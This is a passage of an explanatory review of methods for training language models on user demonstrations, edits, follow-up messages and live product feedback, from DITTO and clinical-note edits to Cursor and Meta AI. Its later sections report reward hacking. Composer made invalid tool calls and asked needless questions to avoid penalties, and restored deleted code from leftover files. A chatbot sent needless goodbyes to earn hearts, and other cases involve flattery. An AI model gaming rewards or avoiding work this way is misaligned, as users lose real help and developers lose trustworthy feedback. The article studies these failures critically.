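R is the average reward of the demonstrations, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. J is a policy's average reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model, and π* is the policy with the highest J.

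The proof uses the identity J(π̂) = J(π*) − β · D(π̂, π*). Substituting this into the condition and writing out J(π̂) cancels the divergences and reduces the condition to "the average reward of π̂ is greater than R", which is what the lemma was supposed to establish. The algebra is correct, but it gives no independent reason to expect the model to do better, and it would apply equally to a model trained in any other way.

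The claim is also hard to reconcile with the assumption behind the preference pairs. DITTO ranks the user's text first on the assumption that her writing earns the highest possible reward on average. If that is true, no model can beat her on average, although it could beat a few of her weaker texts. If she isn't that good, the model can overtake her, but then some of the pairs rank her text above a better draft, and training makes the model less likely to produce that draft.

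Lap times can show that a learner in a racing game has overtaken its teacher, but the standard for writing in Ruth's style is Ruth's own writing. Claude with TICL beat the real authors in slightly more than half of comparisons, meaning that GPT-4o judged its text to be more like the author's other writing than a text the author had written. A caricature could also win such a comparison, and Shaikh and colleagues noticed that few-shot GPT-4 sometimes overdid an author's style embarrassingly. DITTO beat the authors in only 25% and 10% of comparisons.

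"Better" could also mean something else. Ruth may recognise a good email without being able to write one, or she may judge an email by whether Tom replies with a delivery date. A model could outdo her by either standard, but neither evaluation tested this, because participants never compared DITTO's emails with their own and nobody sent the emails to see how recipients replied.

### Style and intention

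The author tests measure resemblance to a person's past behaviour. The user study comes closer to measuring preference, since people chose the email they liked. It is harder to say whether DITTO learned what those people were trying to achieve, and Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether it changes a model's values or only its style.

Two participants' emails illustrate the difficulty. One participant turned GPT-4's polite draft about a film into a breathless message about *Tenet* and cut the line "I hope you're doing well!" DITTO's email about a new recipe captured some of her chattiness but opened with a similar line, "Hey friend! Hope you're doing well." It also had to invent the dish, because her demonstration about a film didn't mention what she cooked. The other participant replaced a vague request for guidance with a specific question about which members of a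 department were taking students that summer. DITTO's email for a related task asked which programmes were still open and when their deadlines were. The model seems to have picked up more than style here, and perhaps it had learned to ask questions the recipient could answer. It could equally have copied the kind of question in the demonstration.

Small sets of examples can affect a model's choices as well as its phrasing. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10 to 100 examples of appropriate behaviour in Arab countries and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Supervised fine-tuning and DITTO both did better than DPO alone, and all three improved on the original model. However, another AI model had paraphrased the examples from sources such as travel guides, so they didn't come from individual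 users. Even DPO on the full dataset of about 31,000 pairs raised accuracy on the English questions only from 63.3% to 67.0%, while GPT-5.4 scored 79.2% without this training.

Choosing the right custom for a country is different from understanding why someone wants an email written a certain way. DITTO's pairs mark Ruth's email as better without giving a reason, so they are underspecified in the same way as her deleted paragraph. The user study contained some of the missing evidence. Participants who started from GPT-4's draft changed nearly half of it on average, but DITTO trained only on their finished emails, not on what they had crossed out.

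## What can a model learn from the way people edit its drafts?

Few people write demonstrations for an AI model, but many edit its drafts because they need the text. When Ruth edits an email before sending it to Tom, the software can keep her request, the draft and the version she sent. Unlike the data that DITTO trained on, this record includes what she deleted. Creating the record takes her no extra work, and she has a stronger reason than a paid annotator to get the email right.

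### Three signals in one edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that each such record holds three training signals, which researchers usually study separately. Here, x is Ruth's request, y is the draft and y′ is her edited version.

- **A text to imitate.** Supervised fine-tuning can make y′ more likely as an answer to x.
- **A preference pair.** Ruth changed y into y′, so she presumably prefers y′, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) can train on the pair.
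- **A cost.** The amount she changed measures how far the draft was from what she needed, and reinforcement learning can try to reduce it.

The usual measure of how much a user changed a draft is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited version. If Ruth deletes a 12-word opening from a 60-word draft and replaces three words further down, the distance is 15, or 0.25 per word of the draft.

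This measure doesn't reflect how much each edit matters. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" counts as 1 and cutting the greeting counts as 12, though a wrong delivery date would do more harm than a greeting. *Evaluating LLM Alignment for Patient Message Response Drafting* (Seegmiller, 2026) proposes measuring clinicians' editing load by the content and themes they have to change.

A draft that Ruth sends unchanged provides no preference pair, but supervised fine-tuning would still treat it as a text to imitate. That is risky if she was in a hurry. In *Editing with AI*, nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, partly by editing a model's drafts. The drafts were mostly accurate but contained occasional errors, and the study found signs of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An unchanged sentence is therefore only weak evidence that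 the editor checked it.

### An edit only has to be an improvement

Even when Ruth does edit, she may stop as soon as the email is good enough. Supervised fine-tuning would then teach the model to copy a clumsy second paragraph that she didn't bother to fix.

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) proposed a method called coactive learning, in which the user's response only has to be better than what the system offered, not the best possible. The main example was web search. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks on B and D, she would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though some other order may be better still.

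They describe the quality of this feedback with a number α between 0 and 1. Let U be the value of a text to the user, and y* the best possible text. Her edit is α-informative if

U(y′) − U(y) ≥ α × [U(y*) − U(y)].

Suppose a draft is worth 4 to Ruth, the best email would be worth 10, and her edited version is worth 7. She has closed half of the gap, so the condition holds for α = 0.5. The learner never sees these values. For a simple linear model of what users value, Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that the average shortfall from the best output over T rounds is at most

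(average error in the feedback) / α + C / (α√T),

where C is a constant that depends on the problem. The error is the amount by which an edit misses the promised improvement. Halving the second term takes four times as many edits. More edits don't reduce the first term unless the errors also become smaller or rarer. Smaller improvements slow learning down, since halving α doubles the bound, but they don't prevent it.

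Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behaviour can provide such feedback, using recordings of 16 students searching Google for answers to ten questions. The order of results inferred from a student's clicks was better than the original for about 60% of queries, worse for about 10%, and identical for most of the rest.

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) applied coactive learning to language models. Its algorithm, CoRLL, pairs each draft with its improved version and trains on the pairs with DPO. Another language model, trained to be an expert at the task, stood in for the user. In one test, the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of each summary, and the model being trained still improved.

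The model also learned from data in which many of the pairs were wrong. As the model's drafts got better, the simulated expert often failed to improve on them. In a deliberately noisy version of the test, the share of pairs that favoured the worse text rose above 35% for summaries and 45% for an assistant's answers. Most of these mistakes were probably small, because the simulated expert offered the best of several attempts even when none beat the draft. A real user who misremembers a contract could introduce a much larger error.

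Tucker and colleagues also compared coactive feedback with the usual kind, in which a person chooses between two of the model's drafts. GPT-4 rated the coactively trained model's summaries above the starting model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on choices. Unlike a choice between drafts, an edit can introduce something the model would rarely have written itself. However, the test favoured the edits, because they came from the same expert that defined what a good summary was.

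### Thorough and partial editors

Misra and colleagues worked out when each of the three signals should be most useful. For supervised fine-tuning, this depends on γ, the minimum chance that a user turns a draft straight into the best response. Under their assumptions, one edit reduces the distance between the model's typical output and the ideal to at most (1 − γ) times what it was. At most 20% of the distance remains when γ is 0.8, but up to 90% may remain when γ is 0.1. A model that imitates the edited texts can end up as far from the ideal as they are, however many it sees.

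The bound for DPO doesn't contain this term, because DPO uses only the direction of the edit. The bound does require pairs that cover the kinds of text the trained model might write, and it assumes that users are more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse, by a ratio that reflects how much better it is. Learning from the cost should work best when a simple formula can predict the cost and the starting model already produces good answers fairly often. Misra and colleagues analysed this third approach but didn't test it, because it was difficult to implement.

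Misra and colleagues adapted two writing tasks, summaries and emails, from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). A language model again played the user, working from a hidden list of preferences such as "second person narrative" and "brief". A thorough editor applied the whole list to every draft, while a partial editor applied only some of it each time. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then had a thorough editor correct 200 new drafts. The table shows the average edit cost per word of the draft, where lower is better.

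| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

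As the theory predicts, supervised fine-tuning did much worse on summaries when the model learned from the partial editor. DPO on the thorough editor's summaries was worse than no training. Models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers trimmed the repetition from all outputs before scoring.

Adding the two losses worked far better on summaries than using either alone. The supervised loss probably helps by making the edited text itself more likely, which DPO alone doesn't guarantee. But on the partial editor's emails, the combination did no better than an untrained model, although DPO alone did well. Misra and colleagues suspect they gave the two losses the wrong relative weights.

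Their other way of combining the signals postpones the choice of method until the models are in use. Developers train one model with each method and one with the combined loss, and the software tracks how much users edit each model's drafts. It mostly uses the model whose drafts have needed the least editing on average, but occasionally tries the others in case an early result was misleading. Users have to do some extra editing while the software identifies the best model.

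In the worst of the four settings, either combination trailed the best method by about 0.16, compared with 0.58 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.87 for DPO. Combining the signals therefore seems a sensible precaution when developers don't know how thoroughly people edit. The pattern was similar with a different language model as the test user, but that user had the same hidden preferences. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds for human editors, who make mistakes and whose preferences may change.

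### Writing the preference down

CIPHER, the earlier system by Gao and colleagues, stores written descriptions of the user's preferences, much like the note about Ruth's emails to suppliers, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They argued that training a copy for each of millions of users would be expensive, and that fine-tuning a model after its safety tests could make the results unreliable.

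When a user substantially edits a draft, CIPHER prompts a language model to describe a preference that would explain the change, then stores the description with a numerical representation of the request. For a new request, it retrieves the descriptions stored with the most similar earlier requests, combines them and adds the result to the prompt. If the user then changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the combined description with the new request. The user can read and correct the descriptions.

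GPT-4 wrote the drafts, and a second use of GPT-4 played a user whose preferences depended on the document. For example, emails about personal problems had to be informal with no closing, while reports to superiors needed a professional greeting. Over 200 emails, the best version of CIPHER reduced the average edit from about 156 tokens to 42. When the prompt included the true preference, the average edit was 9 tokens. CIPHER's reduction was smaller for summaries, from 241 tokens to 165.

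Storing one general description for all requests made the summaries worse than learning nothing, with an average edit of about 290 tokens or more.

Less editing also didn't mean that CIPHER had correctly inferred why users made their edits. In the version that needed the least editing on emails, the inferred description matched the correct type of document only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A description such as "short and clear" can save the user work without capturing what distinguishes a letter to a friend from a report.

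The evidence from people is limited. In 11 of 15 comparisons, seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of a system that put past edits directly in the prompt. Three people who edited CIPHER's summaries left 60% unchanged, compared with 77% when the system was given the true preference. But Gao and colleagues told these editors which preferences to apply, so the test doesn't show whether CIPHER can learn a person's own preferences.

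### When the editor knows more than the model

The edits so far have reflected preferences, but an edit can also add information. Suppose Ruth adds "as you promised on the phone on Tuesday" to her email. The model had no record of the call, so it couldn't have written this. If it trains on enough emails like that, it may learn to mention phone calls that never happened.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied records of 30,000 patient visits in the United States, from more than 50 specialties, for which clinicians had edited notes drafted by an AI product. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one ungrounded edit, meaning a change to the medical content that the model's input didn't support. Such an edit can be correct, because the clinician might have known a recent test result or remembered an unrecorded conversation.

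The estimate is rough. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 and confirmed 80% of those, which gives 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%. With a sample that small, anything from about a third to just over half is plausible. The calculation also leaves out any ungrounded edits that the language model missed.

When a user adds a test result that the model didn't have, the edit distorts all three signals. The edited note trains the model to imitate a fact it cannot know, the preference pair rewards that fact, and the cost penalises the draft for leaving it out. The edit still meets coactive learning's condition, because the new note is better. Training therefore treats a draft with an invented result in the right format as closer to the target than a draft that honestly leaves the result out.

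Jeong and colleagues sort edits along three dimensions:

- **Clinical or non-clinical.** A clinical edit changes the medical content, for example by replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin". A non-clinical edit changes only the wording or layout.
- **Grounded or ungrounded.** This applies only to clinical edits. Adding a diagnosis that the draft missed is grounded if an earlier note mentions it, and ungrounded if no earlier note does.
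- **Global or personal.** Most clinicians would make a global edit, such as correcting a wrong diagnosis. A personal edit reflects individual taste, such as a liking for bullet points.

The researchers couldn't publish the real edits, so they built a semi-synthetic dataset from 5,821 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a public collection of patient records. Three small open models read each patient's earlier notes and drafted the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the summary a clinician had written, first in content and then in style. The editing was therefore simulated, though the added facts came from clinicians. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and found them all reasonable.

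### Training on raw and filtered edits

Supervised fine-tuning on the raw edited summaries made the models' summaries more like the clinicians', but less faithful to the patients' records. Jeong and colleagues then filtered the data. GPT-5.5 compared each draft with its edited version and the earlier notes, and split the changes into single-purpose edits. The filter reversed edits that the notes didn't support, removing added text and restoring text that had been deleted or replaced. The rest of the edited summary stayed in the training data.

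The table gives results for two of the models. MEDCON measures how well the medical terms in a summary match those in the clinician's version, on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy score, from 1 to 5, rates how well the earlier notes support the summary.

| Model and training data | MEDCON | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, no training | 0.229 | 2.32 |
| Gemma 3 4B, raw edits | 0.359 | 2.14 |
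| Gemma 3 4B, grounded edits | 0.355 | 3.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no training | 0.253 | 3.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, raw edits | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, grounded edits | 0.371 | 3.32 |

Filtering preserved nearly all of the gain in MEDCON, restored Qwen's accuracy almost to its original level, and raised Gemma's well above where it started. When the researchers removed only some of the ungrounded edits from Qwen's data, accuracy rose steadily with the share removed, while MEDCON hardly changed, so even an imperfect filter is useful. The steady MEDCON score is not very surprising, because the researchers had already removed unsupported statements from the clinicians' summaries used for that test, so a model couldn't raise its score by guessing them.

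Nurse practitioners compared the summaries for ten admissions, judging only how well the earlier notes supported them. They rated the model trained on raw edits worse than the untrained model in eight cases and better in two. They rated the model trained on grounded edits better than the untrained model in three cases, equal in six and worse in one. Ten cases are too few for precise percentages, but the results agree with the automatic scores.

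Replacing the edits with summaries that the clinicians had written themselves didn't solve the problem, and all three models became less faithful to the records. Like an edit, a demonstration can teach a model to invent facts if its author knew something that the model doesn't.

The filter has its own weaknesses. On 150 edits to Gemma's drafts, its labels for what was grounded matched clinicians' annotations 78% of the time. GPT-5.5 both simulated the edits and sorted them, which may have made the sorting easier. When Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the edits instead, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to about 2.85. Some edits may also look ungrounded only because MIMIC-III lacks the note that would support them.

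Personal edits were much harder to identify. The tagger's labels matched the experts' on only 13 of 25 edits, about the rate expected by chance, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. When a stricter filter also removed edits tagged as personal, nurse practitioners rated the trained model's summaries better supported than the untrained model's in five cases and worse in four. The stricter filter also reduced the improvement in how closely Qwen's and Llama's summaries matched the clinicians', so some of the discarded edits were probably useful to everyone.

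Whether a model should learn from personal edits depends on who it serves. If one doctor likes bullet points, her own assistant should learn that, but a model that pools edits from a whole hospital should ignore it. A single edit rarely shows whether the change is a personal preference, so the tagger had to guess whether most clinicians would have made it. Giving several clinicians the same draft and seeing which edits they have in common would be a more direct test.

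## Can everyday use of a product serve as training?

Most people who get a poor draft from an assistant type another message rather than edit or rate the draft. When Ruth answers a four-paragraph email draft with "Shorter, please", she only wants her email written, but she has also explained what was wrong with the first attempt. Products with millions of users constantly collect such replies, along with records of which suggestions people accepted or ignored. Developers who train on these records get far more feedback than paid annotators could write, and it comes from the people the product is for. However, users react to what they can see while they work, which may differ from what they need.

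### Learning from the next message

A language model can often fix a mistake once a user points it out. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) turn this ability into a training method that needs no reward model, preference pairs or better answer to copy. In ordinary distillation, a model learns to match the probabilities of another model, called the teacher. This method is a form of self-distillation, so the teacher is the same model after it has read the user's next message.

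Take a request x, the model's answer y and the user's next message o. Once the message arrives, software puts the request to the model again, this time with the message attached and an instruction to use it as a guide. The model doesn't write a second answer. The software runs the original answer through it and records the probability the model now gives to each token. The signal for token i is

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

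Training makes a token more likely when this log-ratio is positive and less likely when it is negative.

In an invented example, the assistant begins Ruth's email with "Hope", the first word of a pleasantry, and she replies, "Skip the small talk." With her reply in the prompt, the probability of "Hope" falls from 0.60 to 0.05, so its signal is log(0.05 / 0.60), or about −2.5. A later word whose probability rises from 0.30 to 0.45 gets about +0.4, and one that stays at 0.80 gets 0. Her reply therefore gives each token its own signal, whereas a thumbs-down would have rated only the email as a whole. The update changes how the model behaves when the reply is not in the prompt, so next time it should leave out the pleasantry without being told.

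Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted these signals for 24 exchanges. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, the words "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative values. When the next message had nothing to do with the answer, such as "What is 27*4?" after a request for an email, the values stayed close to zero. This is useful because many messages aren't feedback. Sometimes, though, a change of subject produced slightly positive values, as if the user had approved. A user who gives up and closes the window sends no next message, so the conversation provides no signal about the answer that made them leave.

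Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the method, which they present as an idealisation. They assume that users tend to choose messages with a high reward, and that the model takes account of a message as a perfect statistician would. The average signal for an answer is then r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r is the user's hidden reward. A similar Z cancelled in the derivation of direct preference optimisation because it depended only on the request, but this one also depends on the answer, so it stays. If an answer pleased Ruth by the same large amount whatever she wrote next, log Z would equal r and the signal would be zero. The formula therefore doesn't show that training raises the user's reward, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

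### Training on 14,000 conversations

The main test used WildChat, a public collection of conversations. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), WildChat users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a subset, about 3% of the original conversations, that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. About 14,000 conversations in the subset included at least one follow-up message, and these yielded about 50,000 interactions. The last column of the table shows a separate run on the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat.

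| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Qwen3-8B, after random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

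In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with standard ones. IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions that software can verify, such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. Qwen3-8B, the larger model, improved on every test, but mostly only slightly. Its 1.1-point rise on IFEval amounts to about six of the 541 requests. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval but got worse at the hard prompts, which are mainly mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that weaker models interpret follow-up messages less reliably. When trained on random conversations, even the larger model got slightly worse at the hard prompts.

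The users' reactions seem to have produced the gains. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the logs and ignored the reactions, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

However, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written those answers, so the Qwen models were learning from complaints about other models' mistakes, some of which they might never have made. The people in WildChat also never used the changed models, so this was only half of a round of interactive training. It shows that ordinary conversations contain a usable signal, but it didn't test what happens when users respond to a model that has learned from them.

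Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models through interactions with simulated users. In one test, Qwen3-8B served as both the judge and a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. After 50 interactions, the judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200, in over 95%. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted to the new ones. In another test, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones.

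These users were easy to learn from because they were instructed to comment on each answer only in terms of their own stated preferences, and the first judge was instructed to ignore factual accuracy. Real users also object to things a model got right. *WildReward* (2026) found that people in WildChat gave negative feedback when a model correctly refused a sensitive request. Self-distillation cannot independently check such complaints, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

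Related methods have been unstable even on tasks with checkable answers. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a model with 9 billion weights that learned only from its own hindsight scored 5.5 points lower on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, than before that training. *I-SDPO* (2026) reports that a hindsight teacher helps while a model fails at everything, but that the teacher's biases can interfere once the model starts to succeed. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), where the model diagnosed its own failures, about a third of its hints were wrong or empty. A user's message at least adds information from outside the model, though the model still has to interpret it.

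One commercial coding model already learns from a similar comparison, using the company's hints instead of users' messages. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a long task in which the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. One bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. So the developers insert a reminder of the available tools at that point, see how the model's probabilities change, and train the model towards the changed probabilities for that turn only. The company uses reinforcement learning for feedback from its customers.

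### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). The training described here took place before both changes.

The editor's completion model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, say that it handles over 400 million requests a day. Bad suggestions break a programmer's concentration, and sometimes no model could guess what she will do next, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing. One way is to put a filter in front of the model. The rival product GitHub Copilot appeared to do this in 2022, hiding suggestions that a small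 separate model scored below 15%. Cursor instead changed the completion model itself, using three rewards:

- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion,
- −0.25 if she rejects it,
- 0 if the model shows nothing.

If she would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average reward for showing a suggestion is greater than 0, the reward for showing nothing, only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. To set a different threshold t, developers would use rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Developers don't have to supply p, because training makes suggestions more likely in the kinds of situation where programmers have tended to accept them, and less likely elsewhere.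 Cursor's real formula is more complicated because it also accounts for the length of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

Each update needs on-policy data, so Cursor has to release every new version to programmers and collect their reactions to it. This took one and a half to two hours when Jackson and colleagues wrote. Few developers could collect human reactions that quickly.

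The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. On these figures, the benefit was fewer interruptions, which the model was rewarded for, rather than a greater number of useful completions.

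However, acceptance is a weak measure of quality. A programmer may accept a suggestion because she missed a subtle bug, which gives a reward of 0.75, or reject a correct one because she would rather do it another way, which gives a penalty of 0.25.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, the model behind its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving the instructions, and that training on real users avoids the errors introduced by simulating them.

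Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from customers' interactions with the current version. Software converts the customers' responses into rewards, and a training run adjusts the weights. The new version then has to pass tests for unexpected declines in performance, including the company's own CursorBench. If it passes, it goes out to customers and the next cycle starts. Each cycle takes about five hours. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a very large batch of interactions. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would make training harder, because the training could keep strengthening a behaviour after it had stopped being useful.

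Jackson and colleagues ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different customers different versions at the same time. The agent's edits survived in customers' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. They don't give baseline rates or sample sizes, so it is hard to judge how much these gains matter. Some of the drop in dissatisfied messages may also be due to faster responses rather than better code.

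Whether an edit survives is still a better measure than whether a programmer pressed a key, because she has had time to run the code and perhaps undo the change. But some code survives because nobody examined it, as can happen with a draft email that Ruth sends unaltered.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that doesn't improve what it was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's training on live users.

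The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to open files or run programs. If a call was invalid, Cursor's software left the example out of training. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, an agent with a 30% chance of success averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 when it makes a real attempt and 0 when it makes an invalid call.

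Training strengthened the broken calls even though its data contained no examples of them, likely because the probabilities of the model's possible outputs have to add up to 1. Each penalty for an honest attempt at a hard task made such attempts less likely and everything else more likely, including the broken calls, which were never penalised. Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate, but this process would produce them without the model planning them. The researchers fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

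The second case was harder to spot because it involved asking the user questions, which an agent should do when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking a question instead. The reward formula never penalised asking too often, and the share of responses that contained an edit fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this while monitoring the agent and changed the formula until that share stabilised.

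In both cases Composer could get a neutral result by not doing the work. Tab's reward also allows this by design, since showing nothing earns 0. That is reasonable for a completion model, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug loses time if it responds with a needless question. The developers learned only after the model had changed that zero was the wrong reward for avoiding the task.

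### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward formula can contain a flaw. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and that each attempted hack shows developers a flaw to fix.

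The last step is true but assumes what is in dispute, because a hack is possible only where the reward fails to capture what users want. Users can expose a hack only if they notice the fault and the software counts their reaction against the model. They could hardly have missed an agent that kept issuing broken commands, but Cursor's software was discarding those examples. For the clarifying questions, Jackson and colleagues cite the company's monitoring of edit rates as evidence. Cursor has also caught hacks in its simulations by monitoring, such as when Composer 2.5, during training, recovered deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it.

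The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, similarly argues that training on viewers' feedback carries less risk of reward hacking than using a reward model, because the feedback reflects real preferences. In a live test, watch time rose by 0.61% with viewers' feedback and by 0.54% with the reward model. But the feedback was itself based on how long people watched. Longer watch time can't show whether viewers were better off or whether the system had learned to keep them watching videos they would later regret.

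Meta tried something similar with its chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would put a heart on a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, often in conversations about relationships or companionship, so this reward was based on a small and unusual share of the chatbot's use. They added it to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety and compared three versions of the chatbot, with at least a million prompts each.

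| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said "bye" turn after turn. Even the version with the lower weight answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. The model learned to write as if a pleasant conversation were ending, because people often add a heart at that point. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to include a heart.

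Hearts from real users didn't reveal the hack, since the version with the most needless goodbyes received the most hearts. Han and colleagues found it by reading the outputs, and also noticed that the chatbot now asked about half as many follow-up questions. They dealt with the hack by choosing a lower weight, and suggest that future training should pursue hearts only among answers that already score well for helpfulness.

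Hearts rose by 28%, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million prompts. Some of that increase was meaningful, since the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which many people may have liked. But the hearts seem to have carried little information about whether an answer was correct, since the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes marked down justified refusals, as users in WildChat had done. OpenAI had a related problem on a larger scale in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users.

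### When the user cannot see the result

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how far this kind of learning depends on what users can see. Small Qwen3 models worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In the most relevant condition, the judge was a separate model that read the user's reaction but never saw the outcome. All the users were simulated.

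In the first setting, an online shop, the user knew whether the agent had bought the right product. Models that trained on the true outcome rose from about 13 to 62 points out of 100 within a week. With an early version of the judge, three of five models fell to almost zero after the first night. They had learned from one to three polite goodbyes, in which a user warmly thanked the agent for trying and left without a product. A stricter judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five models at 53 to 60 points for two weeks.

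In the second setting, the agent handled customer service for an airline and a shop. The customers, played by Gemini, couldn't see the company's database. One asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights and then replied that everything was perfect, although the agent hadn't completed the task. The strict judge interpreted such thanks correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted, the customer had thanked the agent for a task it had failed. On airline tasks, the success rate of the larger of the two models fell from 25% to 2% in 30 days, while the rate for models that learned from the true outcome rose from 28% to 35%.

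The comparison has limits. There were only three models in each condition, and even those trained on the true outcome got worse overall, mainly because they did worse on phone-support tasks, which they had never practised. The smaller model's airline score didn't change under the strict judge. Simulated customers may also thank more readily than real ones. But interpreting thanks better could not have solved the main problem, because the customers didn't have the information.

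Programmers are better placed than those customers to spot errors, because they can run the code. If Composer's edit crashes the program, the user will probably notice and complain, so Jackson and colleagues' argument applies. It doesn't apply to a security hole, or to an error that appears only with unusual data. An experienced programmer will also catch mistakes that a beginner accepts.

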